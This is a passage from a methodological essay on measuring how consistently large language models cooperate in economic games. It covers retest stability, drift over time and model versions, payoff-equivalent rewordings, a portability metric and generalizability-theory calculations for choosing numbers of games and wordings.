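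### Perfect repetition without a trait

Setting the temperature to 0 can make almost any model repeat itself. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos checked this and got the same sequence of moves on every repeat, so they ran each condition once. Commercial endpoints are less predictable. For example, Llama 3.3 70B split its answers almost evenly at temperature 0 in Pal and colleagues' experiments. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore recommends retesting even at that setting.

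It also recommends accounting for caching, in which a provider stores work from earlier requests and reuses it. If the provider reuses the answer itself, the second run is a copy of the first.

A perfect retest at temperature 0 shows that the software is repeatable. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests whether models know how likely they are to be right, some models returned identical text in all 40 repeats, giving a retest correlation of 1.00. The researchers called this "code-stability" and distinguished it from agreement between different versions of a test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that the setting with the highest reliability may also be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

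Identical results across runs do not guarantee that a model will cooperate as much when the prompt changes. The three larger models tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cooperated 100% of the time in every run, and their cooperation largely held when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs. But when the researchers renamed the actions from Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square, the models' cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52%, and the spread across runs rose from zero to between 13 and 29 percentage points.

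Repetition can also come from a calculation. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They repeated each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Across repeats, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but a larger standard deviation means less stability.)

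Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are increasingly consistent because they calculate the expected value of each option and choose the larger one. If so, repeating the test mainly confirms that the models can do the arithmetic. A model that had memorized the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma would be just as consistent.

### The same model on a later date

Han and colleagues include a limited retest of cooperation itself. Their main experiment tested whether the size of the payoffs matters when the incentives stay the same. Copies of a model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, framed as a criminal interrogation, in which each player tried to keep its penalties low. The basic penalties were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10.

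The researchers multiplied all of these payoffs by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not the best move. They combined the factors with five languages and four pairings of cooperative and selfish descriptions, and played each combination ten times, for 10,000 games in all. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten factors.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
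|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

A range can't be negative, so noise alone produces some of it. Judging by the width of the reported confidence intervals, noise would typically produce a range of around 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5. To test whether the observed ranges were larger than noise would explain, the researchers shuffled the factor labels among the games and recalculated the range 2,000 times. Shuffling rarely produced ranges as large as the observed ones for any model, including Claude. The models also changed in different directions as the penalties grew. Grok went from mostly defecting when they were tiny to mostly cooperating when they were large, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative.

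The retest covered one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at four of the ten factors:

| Factor | Original cooperation rate | Absolute difference in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.872 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.038 |

Three of the four differences are small enough to be sampling noise. The fourth, 0.038, is about twice its standard error if the repeat had as many games as the original, but a difference that size occurs by chance often enough in four comparisons that it is weak evidence of a real change. The rise from 0.694 to 0.872 between the first two factors is far larger than any of these differences, so the effect of payoff size in this model is very unlikely to be due to chance in one batch. A researcher who had tested only one factor would have reported a repeatable cooperation rate without learning that it depended on the choice of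 units.

Han and colleagues describe the repeat as limited and don't extend its result to other models, languages or factors. The repeat can't yield an ICC, because it covered only one model and so has no between-model variance. It is also unclear which kind of retest it was. They assembled their data between early August and early September 2026, but they kept no time stamps for individual requests and don't state how far apart the two batches were. The endpoint's name, unlike those of the other four models in the table, included no date, so Google could have pointed it to a newer build between the batches.

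Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, ran a much more thorough retest over time, though with a physics problem instead of a game. They sent the problem to one dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and graded the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no significant drift over the three months.

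Within each week, however, the scores rose and fell during each day, in a pattern that differed between days. These regular changes accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and their highest and lowest points were 0.139 apart. The researchers suspect that providers use less computation per answer when demand is high, but they couldn't observe the servers. The study tested one model on one problem, and cooperation may not follow the same pattern.

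If a model's behavior varies with the time of day or week, a researcher who tests one model on Monday morning and another on Saturday night could mistake that variation for a difference between the models. Alternating between the models in random order over several days prevents this at no extra cost. Recording the exact time of each request lets others check whether timing affected the results.

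The endpoint itself can also change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models on a materials-science task for 18 months. A change to one endpoint on 20 November 2024 shifted its prediction error sharply within a day. The paper recommends reporting test dates and suggests using models with downloadable, fixed weights for work that needs long-term stability.

Reliability can also depend on how a model is accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared models accessed by a program through an API with the same models in their public chat windows. On a common-sense reasoning test, the test-retest reliability of GPT-5.4 with extended thinking was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chat window. The gap was smaller on most other tests. A chatbot adds its own system prompt and settings, so it is a different test subject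 from the API model.

### Successor versions

*From Prompts to Constructs* argues that evidence of reliability for one model version does not carry over to the next. Developers change their models often, so a published cooperation rate may describe a model that customers can no longer use. Scores can still be similar across versions. The same paper cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a standard personality questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and its scores stayed stable although the period spanned two versions. The scores changed when a prompt assigned the model a personality, so the finding of stability applies to the model with its default prompt.

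Training can also move a whole family of models in one direction. Mikaelson and colleagues tested five generations of OpenAI models on the token gamble, which is worth 10 tokens on average. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble as highly as a sure 7.57 tokens, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The older models were cautious and the newer ones were nearly risk-neutral, so even a careful measurement of GPT-4.1 would have been a poor guide to its successors. Responses to defection can change too, as they did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

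Two versions of a model can have the same average score and still behave differently. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini to classify twelve school mathematics tasks, then repeated the test seven weeks later, after Google had replaced version 2.5 Flash with 3 Flash. Gemini got seven of the twelve right both times, but they were not the same seven. A retest of a newer version should therefore compare the conditional cooperation rates as well as the overall one.

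In the mathematics study, the date and the version changed together. A researcher can separate their effects by running the old and new versions in the same week, before the developer withdraws the old one. If the old version still matches its earlier scores and the new one doesn't, the change of version caused the difference.

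## Rewording a game while keeping its payoffs

A model that cooperates in every run of one wording of a game may cooperate far less when the wording changes, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found when they changed the action names to Circle and Square. A researcher can find out how common such drops are by writing several versions of a game with the same payoffs and comparing the model's choices across them.

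*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two wordings of a game as payoff-equivalent if their actions can be matched one-to-one so that every combination of choices gives each player the same payoff in both. For example, if Circle stands for Cooperate and Square for Defect, two Circles must give the payoffs of mutual cooperation, and a Circle against a Square must give those of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. The definition doesn't cover who the other player is or what the player should aim for, and some researchers have changed those too while counting the game as the same.

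### Building the wordings

The easiest change is to the labels. "Defect" sounds bad, so researchers often replace the action names with letters. But a model may favour one letter over another, or whichever option comes first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes a program that addresses this. For each trial, it draws one of six letter pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, which earlier researchers had picked because they suggest neither cooperation nor defection. In every round, it shuffles which option comes first and which letter stands for cooperation. A preference for a letter or position then averages out instead of being mistaken for cooperativeness, although measuring the strength of that preference still takes a statistical model. In repeated games, the shuffling makes the history harder to follow, because J may mean "cooperate"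 in one round and "defect" in the next.

Neutral labels remove one influence on the answer, but they don't guarantee that the model works from the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had their four models play 48 games with random payoffs and neutral wording. No model settled into constant cooperation in any of the dilemmas. But the models weren't generally good at finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5 72B and in none for Llama 3 70B.

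Option order matters even in games with no moral overtones. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic safety tests, includes a game in which two players succeed if they pick the same option without communicating. Models succeeded 85% of the time, against 50% by chance. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relying on order can be reasonable here. If both players see the same list, picking the first option is a sensible way to coordinate, and shuffling can take that cue away. In a prisoner's dilemma, the order of the options doesn't help either player, so a sensible player should ignore it.

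Translating a game without changing anything else is harder. When Han and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma in five languages, the effect of payoff size on cooperation differed about twofold between languages in every model. They caution that each language also had its own template wording, so the language itself may not be the cause. Using two or more independent translations into each language would show how much the results differ within a language.

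Giving the game a new story is the most realistic way to reword it and the hardest to control, because a story introduces people, relationships and money that belongs to someone.

### Checking that the payoffs are the same

To check that each wording keeps the payoffs, a researcher can give it to someone who hasn't seen the original and ask them to fill in the payoff table from the text alone. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recommend that every prompt contain the payoff matrix or enough information to reconstruct it exactly. A story without numbers fails this check because readers have to guess how bad each outcome is. That may be one reason adding explicit payoffs to the stories in *GT-HarmBench* made models more self-interested. When the prompts contained only payoffs, across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the vast majority of models defected, which is the Nash equilibrium. To isolate the effect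 of a story, a researcher should compare a story that includes the payoffs with the same payoffs alone.

A model can misread a game's payoffs even when the text states them correctly. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the comprehension test from an earlier experiment with people, which asks, for example, how many points player B receives if A continues and B then stops. Most of the models had an overall success probability above 97%, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B were below 23%. The overall figure multiplies the success rates on each question, so it is low if a model nearly always fails even one, and Mini and Nano both nearly always failed the same one. A researcher comparing wordings can ask these questions after each wording. If a model misreads the payoffs more often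 in one story, a difference in cooperation may only reflect the misreading.

### Portability

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure whether behaviour carries over to a new wording. They call each prompt an environment, e, and split it into two parts:

e = (x, z)

The part x contains everything that affects payoffs, and z contains everything else. In an ultimatum game, x includes the amount of money, the possible offers, the roles, and what happens after an offer is accepted or rejected. The proposer's label, such as "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A", belongs to z.

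For each environment, a model has some probability of taking each action. The researcher picks a summary of those probabilities, T, such as the average amount given. The behaviour is *portable* for that summary if it depends only on x, which means that some function r satisfies

T(x, z) = r(x) for every wording z

Under this condition, a model can give more when there is more to give, but not because the story is about a bonus. This is stricter than requiring the same average in every wording. Suppose a model always gives 20% in one story and $400 in another. If the amounts available are $1,000 and $3,000, it gives $400 on average in both stories but follows a different rule in each.

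The measurement has four steps:

1. Present the game in many wordings, with payoffs drawn from the same range each time, and record the model's actions.
2. Choose some wordings as sources and fit a linear regression that predicts the action from x alone.
3. Fit the same kind of regression to data from a target wording that wasn't among the sources.
4. Use both regressions to predict actions in the target wording that neither has seen, and compare the results.

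If the model's behaviour stays the same when the wording changes, the two regressions estimate the same relationship and should differ only by sampling noise. This is true even if a straight line describes the behaviour badly, because it would fit equally badly in every wording. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because different behaviours can produce the same fitted line.

To compare the regressions, Dong and colleagues pair each prediction with the action the model actually took, which gives one set of pairs for the source regression and another for the target regression. The *total variation distance* between the sets is the largest difference in average score that any rule scoring pairs from 0 to 1 could produce. If the distance is 0.1, using the source regression in place of the target's own changes the average score by at most 0.1 under any such rule, so the researcher doesn't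 have to choose a rule in advance.

To calculate it, Dong and colleagues sort the predictions into at most 20 bins and find the share of test plays in each combination of action a and bin b. With P for the source regression and Q for the target regression,

distance = ½ × the sum over all (a, b) of |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|

The distance depends partly on how many different actions the game allows. Suppose there are two test plays, and the source regression puts play 1 in the low bin and play 2 in the high bin, while the target regression does the opposite. With these predictions, the distance is 0 if the model took the same action in both plays, because P and Q are identical, and 1 if it took different actions, because no pair matches. In a game with thousands of possible answers, few plays share an exact action, so small disagreements between the regressions rarely cancel out.

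### Results across seven games

Dong and colleagues used seven one-shot tasks. Four were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. In the beauty contest, each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a given multiple of the average wins. In the lottery task, the model chooses between two gambles, and in the matrix game it picks one of two actions from a table of random payoffs. ChatGPT wrote 40 alternative wordings of each task by rewriting a base version, guided by two human-written examples.

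Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1 nano played all seven games, both with step-by-step reasoning and with an instruction to give only the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which Dong and colleagues chose as a stronger reasoner, played three of the games. Another model extracted the final choice from each of about 1.9 million answers. It found no usable choice in 196 of them, and the 280 extractions that the researchers checked by hand were all correct.

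The table shows the average distance for each game across the four main models. The last column shows how that distance changed when the models reasoned step by step, so a negative number means behaviour became more portable. The numbers of possible answers follow from the payoff ranges.

| Game | Possible answers | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
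| Matrix game | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Beauty contest | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | 301 to 2,001 | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | 251 to 2,001 | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.525 | −0.044 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over least well between wordings in games that evoke fairness, cooperation or reciprocity. These games also have the most possible answers, so part of the pattern probably comes from how the distance is calculated.

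The paper's other measures also point to an effect, but a smaller one. Without reasoning, regressions fitted to other wordings had a typical prediction error about 3% larger than the target wording's own regression. With reasoning, the error was about 1% larger. Predictions that differed from the target's own regression line by about a quarter of the usual spread of actions around it would produce a 3% increase. The increase was smallest in the lottery (0.3%) and largest in the ultimatum game (3.6%). It was similar in the matrix game (2.6%) and the trust game (2.9%), although the total variation distance in the matrix game was less than half that in the trust game.

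The distance also depends on the type of regression. It averaged 0.349 with linear regression and 0.611 with a random forest, which can fit much more complicated relationships. Prediction error increased by about 2% with both. So the 0.349 doesn't mean that 35% of the models' behaviour changed with the wording. Dong and colleagues also don't report the distance between two samples of the *same* wording, which would show how much of the figure is noise.

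A more familiar measure is how much better a model's choices can be predicted from the payoffs and wording together than from the payoffs alone. On average, adding the wording explained an extra 7.6% of the variance in choices without reasoning and 3.4% with it. These figures varied widely between games. In the matrix game, they were 18.4% without reasoning and 1.7% with it.

Gemma 3 12B had the largest average distance, at 0.437. The others were close together, at 0.308 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.325 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.328 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama was no more portable than the smaller one, despite being almost nine times its size. Reasoning lowered the average distance for all four models, from 0.373 to 0.326 overall, but often raised it in particular games. GPT-4.1 nano's distance rose by 0.206 in the ultimatum game, and Gemma's rose by 0.121 in the dictator game, though it fell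 by 0.611 in the matrix game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when it focuses on the payoffs and hurts when it elaborates on the story. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, as it centred on expected value in the lottery and on fairness in the ultimatum game.

DeepSeek-R1's distances were 0.049 in the lottery, 0.129 in the beauty contest and 0.049 in the matrix game, close to or better than the best of the other models. None of these three games involves sharing money, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning models cooperate consistently.

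### Does a wording effect show misalignment?

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that a model whose behaviour isn't portable can't be fully aligned with the person evaluating it. They assume the evaluator's payoff depends only on x, and that for each x there is exactly one best way for the model to behave. A fully aligned model must then behave that way in every wording, so a model that behaves differently in two payoff-equivalent wordings must be behaving suboptimally in at least one of them.

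The argument is valid, but its assumption of a single best behaviour is strong. The evaluator's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from each action, weighted by how likely the model is to take that action. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so mixing actions never beats always taking the best one. If the model can choose any mixture, there is a single best behaviour only when one action is strictly better than all the others, and an aligned model would then take that action every time. A model that gave 400 dollars in one run and 500 in the next would fail this standard even if the wording stayed the same.

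Many evaluators accept a range of behaviour. Someone who is happy with any split between 40 and 60% would accept a model that gives 45% in one story and 55% in another. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when no single behaviour is best, a model can be perfectly aligned in terms of results even though its choices vary with the wording.

The claim that z doesn't matter to the evaluator is also weak. In the ultimatum and trust games, the best move depends on how the partner will respond, and a story can contain information about that. The inference also doesn't work in reverse, as Dong and colleagues note. A model that defects in every wording is perfectly portable, but few evaluators would call it aligned.

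Being cooperative by nature is different from being aligned. If a model's cooperation depends on details that shouldn't matter, the cooperation rate measured with one wording doesn't describe the model, even if the evaluator would approve of every choice it makes.

### Neutral instructions in the dictator game

Plainer wording can reduce the risk of changing the game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral instructions for the dictator game by hand because they couldn't be sure that variations written by a language model would be neutral. Eight models answered each instruction ten times, giving up to 100 answers per condition. The researchers also tested eight versions each of the system prompt, the amount of money and the unit.

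Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis that the paper cites. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely moved away from an equal split. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were much more erratic, and Mixtral was somewhat erratic too. The share Gemini gave away changed a lot with subtle changes in the instructions. It gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", even though these are the same currency and the payoffs were therefore the same.

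Other changes in the study aren't payoff-equivalent. Some versions replaced the money with litres of water or kilograms of rice, and Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that a different amount or unit isn't exactly the same task. People tend to be less generous with larger sums, whereas Gemini was more generous. Changing the system prompt changes the subject being tested, and long system prompts from commercial chatbots made several models more generous. The paper contradicts itself about Llama, first listing it among the models that moved strongly and later reporting that it didn't change significantly.

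Each model also classified its own answers, so a model that misclassified them could look inconsistent when it wasn't. The plots pool results across the ten instructions and the ten repeats, so a wide spread could come from different answers to different instructions or from different answers to the same one.

### Stable play and unstable questionnaire scores

Saponara and colleagues tested a longer game, in which wording mattered less. In their version of the centipede game, two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player to move either passes or ends the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. If both players pass on all six turns, each gets nothing in one variant and 140 points in the other. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end stops on the first turn. The last player does better by taking 180 points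 than by passing, so the player before should stop first, and so on.

The eight models answered without reasoning, and the researchers took the probability of stopping from each model's next-word probabilities. The models played very differently. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with the fair ending, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn on. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B stopped at almost every turn. Each model's play changed much less with the prompt and stayed similar when the researchers swapped the players' labels or the letters for the two actions. They based this comparison on plots and didn't calculate how much of the variance came from each source.

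This is some of the best evidence that a model's play can stay the same when a game is reworded, but the changes were mild. The researchers swapped letters and compared prompts that told the model to choose as a participant with prompts that told it to predict what a participant would choose. Those are different questions, so switching between them isn't a payoff-equivalent rewording. None of the prompts changed the story. A wording effect would also be hard to detect in a model that almost always stops. Two of the three models that stopped at almost every turn, Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, failed the comprehension test, so their consistency may have little to do with the payoffs.

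A questionnaire gave less stable results for the same models. It measures *social value orientation*, the weight that a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. The subject chooses among nine ways of dividing points between themselves and another person, six times over, and the score is an angle:

angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

A subject who averages 85 points for themselves and 50 for the other person scores 0°, and one who averages 85 for both scores 45°. Angles between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative. Most models' scores changed little when the prompt asked for a prediction instead of a choice, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the order of the nine options doesn't change the available divisions, so the scores should have stayed the same. Instead, they fell on average, although GPT-5.4's rose.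 The scores also showed no relationship to how the models played the centipede game.

### Rates reconstructed from published charts

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report a "strategic robustness" of 0.783 and a 0.307 increase in cooperation when the game's story is about friends rather than business. Both figures are rough estimates. The researchers read cooperation rates off charts in Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) and converted them to approximate counts, without running any models themselves.

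Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four one-shot games, with five background stories and 300 runs per combination. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used snowdrift, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner, and the stag hunt, where a player does best by doing the same. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. These are the reconstructed cooperation rates, first for two chief executives and then for two friends:

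| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% → 32% | 13% → 34% | 17% → 34% | 19% → 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% | 82% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3% → 91% | 14% → 93% | 57% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The average increase in this table is 0.438. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues multiplied it by 0.7 to get 0.307, as a cautious stress test. They say the 30% reduction doesn't estimate the error in reading the charts, so 0.307 isn't a corrected value. They reduced the robustness score in the same way.

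That score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's choices differ between the two stories. The divergence is scaled to run from 0 for identical choices to 1 for choices that never overlap. Without the reduction, the average score would be about 0.69. The reported 95% interval of 0.774 to 0.790 covers only the chance variation in 300 runs, not mistakes in reading the charts, and it doesn't apply to other stories or newer models.

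GPT-3.5 has the highest robustness score, 0.967, mostly because it seldom cooperated in either story. It cooperated in only 19% of business runs of the prisoner's delight, where cooperating was always the better choice. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one decision not to cooperate, it treated 2 points as more than 3. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues rightly warn that a robust model isn't necessarily a competent one.

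### Which rewordings are fair tests

Some or all of the rise from 0 to 99% may be a response to different instructions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-4 has no stable tendency to cooperate. In the business prompt, the model's ultimate goal was the largest profit for its firm. In the friends prompt, it was told to choose what was most beneficial for the friendship and in line with its personal values. The numbers were the same in both, but the points stood for profit in one and for the good of the friendship in the other. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it mentioned the friendship, which fits this reading.

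A rewording is a fair test of consistency if a sensible player who saw both versions would have no reason to choose differently. Describing the other player as a friend can give such a reason, because people expect friends to cooperate, care about what happens to them, and usually see them again even if the game is played only once.

Expecting a friend to cooperate could explain a rise in a selfish player's cooperation only in the stag hunt. There, a selfish player should cooperate if they think the partner will cooperate with a probability above one in six, so they have more reason to cooperate with a friend they trust. In snowdrift, a selfish player should cooperate only if that probability is *below* one in six, so trusting a friend is a reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, expectations make no difference to a selfish player. GPT-4's rise to 99% in the last two games must therefore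 come from something else, such as the goal in the prompt, concern for the friend, or a habit of being nice in stories about friends, but we can't tell which from the data.

Changes to letters, player names, layout and option order pass this test in most games. The exception is pure coordination games, where any shared detail can help players choose the same option. Translations pass if independent translators agree on the payoffs. Changes to the amount or the unit don't pass.

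Stories fall in between. The other player is "Recipient #27" in all of Dong and colleagues' dictator wordings, but the money is a performance bonus in one story and left over from a project in another. Many people would feel more entitled to keep a bonus. Similarly, in one of their ultimatum wordings the player divides a research grant with a collaborator, and in another the player divides a book advance with a co-author, who might already have a claim to half. Some of the variation that they count as a failure of portability could be a reasonable response to details like these.

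A researcher can separate the effect of the setting from that of the relationship by varying them independently. The same game could take place at a firm or at home, with a stranger or a friend, and with the same sentence about the goal in all four versions. If cooperation changes between the firm and the home while the partner stays the same, the wording is probably responsible. If it changes only between stranger and friend, the model is responding to information about its partner, much as a person might. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people's choices depended on whether the game had a Wall Street or a community name.

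Unfair rewordings, which give the model a good reason to act differently, are still worth testing. A firm that lets a model negotiate will describe its partners as old clients, rivals or strangers, and it needs to know how much each description changes the model's behaviour. It should report these results separately from those for labels and option order, because only a response to wording that shouldn't matter counts against the claim that the model has a stable tendency.

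## Dividing the variance among models, wordings and games

A test that covers several games and wordings gives each model many cooperation rates, which differ for several reasons. The intraclass correlation from repeated runs splits their variance into only two parts, lasting differences between models and everything else. *Generalizability theory* splits the second part further, so a researcher can see whether the games, the wordings or chance added the most error to the comparison between models, and can work out how many games, wordings and runs to use.

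The first article on generalizability theory appeared in 1963, and Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues gave the theory its standard form in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). They were dissatisfied with the single error term of classical test theory, and in their preface they call that theory "just a little too tidy to describe the perverse behavior of real data".

### Facets and universe scores

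A *facet* is a circumstance of measurement that could have been different, such as the game, the wording or the opponent. Someone choosing a cooperative model would accept other wordings just as readily as the five the researcher wrote. A model's *universe score* is its average over all the games and wordings that this person would accept. It replaces the true score of classical test theory.

A facet such as the game can affect scores in two ways. If every model gives 10 points less in the dictator game than in the public goods game, the game has a main effect and the ranking of the models stays the same. If some models give less in the dictator game and others give more, the model and the game interact, and the ranking can depend on which game the researcher picked.

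Interactions can be as large as the differences a researcher wants to measure. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study in which two interviewers each questioned the same 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the interaction of survivor and interviewer was 1.82. A survivor's standing therefore depended almost as much on who asked the questions as on how anxious the survivor was. The variance from the interaction of survivor and rater was only 0.27.

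The researcher has to decide whether to cross or nest each facet. In a crossed design, the researcher tests every model under every condition, such as all five wordings. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within one level of another factor, as when each model gets its own set of wordings. Using separate wordings for each model is a bad idea, because a model that happens to get friendlier ones will look more cooperative.

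Whether a facet is treated as random or fixed can also change the coefficient greatly, even with the same data. A facet is random if the conditions tested stand in for others that could have been used equally well, and fixed if the claim is only about the conditions tested.

### Estimating the components

A *generalizability study*, or G study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. The simplest kind has one facet, such as games. In this invented example, four models each play three games once, in one wording, and scores run from 0 to 1.

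| | Public goods | Trust | Dictator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The researcher first computes a mean square for each source:

- Models: the variance of the four model means, times the 3 games, is 0.140.
- Games: the variance of the three game means, times the 4 models, is 0.120.
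- Residual: subtract the model's mean and the game's mean from each score and add back the overall mean. Square the results, add them up, and divide by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6. This gives 0.0233.

The means of models and games still contain residual variation, so the first two mean squares are too large by one residual mean square. Subtracting it and dividing by the number of scores behind each mean gives the *variance components*:

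model = (0.140 − 0.0233) / 3 = 0.039

game = (0.120 − 0.0233) / 4 = 0.024

residual = 0.023

The model component equals the average covariance between pairs of games. It is large when the models that score high in one game also score high in the others, as they should if cooperativeness is a trait of the model. The residual combines the interaction of model and game with noise between runs, because each model played each game only once. Running each combination several times would separate the two.

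Software does this calculation for larger tables. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses the lmer function in the statistics program R.

### Relative and absolute decisions

A buyer who wants the most cooperative of several models makes a relative decision. A hard game lowers every model's score equally, so the game's main effect does no harm and only the residual counts as error. Averaging over the three games divides that error by three:

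generalizability coefficient = model / (model + residual / games) = 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.0078) = 0.83

This is the correlation to expect between the models' scores on two tests, each with its own fresh draw of three games.

A buyer who requires a model to cooperate in at least 70% of rounds makes an absolute decision. An easy set of games would now help a model pass, so the game component joins the error:

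index of dependability = model / (model + residual / games + game / games) = 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.0078 + 0.0081) = 0.71

The index of dependability, which measures how reliable the models' absolute scores are, can't be higher than the generalizability coefficient, which measures how reliable their ranking is. A ranking of models may therefore be trustworthy even when the percentages used to produce it are not.

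### Choosing how many games, wordings and runs

A *decision study*, or D study, takes the components from a G study and calculates the coefficient for designs that nobody has run yet. In the following example, which is also invented, every model plays every game in every wording. "Wording" here means a template, such as one story with one pair of action labels and one layout, that the researcher can apply to all the games. The components, on a scale where cooperation runs from 0 to 1, are:

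| Source | Variance | Typical size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.020 | 14 |
| Model by game | 0.030 | 17 |
| Model by wording | 0.010 | 10 |
| Residual | 0.040 | 20 |

With *g* games and *w* wordings, the coefficient for ranking models is

model / (model + model by game / *g* + model by wording / *w* + residual / (*g* × *w*))

Four games and five wordings leave an error of 0.0075 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.0115, so the coefficient is 0.020 / 0.0315, or 0.63. Other designs compare as follows:

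| Games | Wordings | Prompts per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 0.81 |

Doubling the number of wordings raises the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.68, while doubling the number of games raises it to 0.75 with the same total number of prompts. The model-by-game component is the largest part of the error, and only adding games reduces it. With four games, even an unlimited number of wordings would raise the coefficient only to 0.73. More runs of the same 20 prompts would help less still, because they reduce only the part of the residual that comes from run-to-run noise. Even if the whole residual were noise, the coefficient could rise only to 0.68.

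These components also show how much a retest can mislead. If the whole residual is run-to-run noise, 100 runs of a single prompt give an intraclass correlation of 0.99, but the same data give a coefficient of 0.33 for a buyer who will use a different game and wording.

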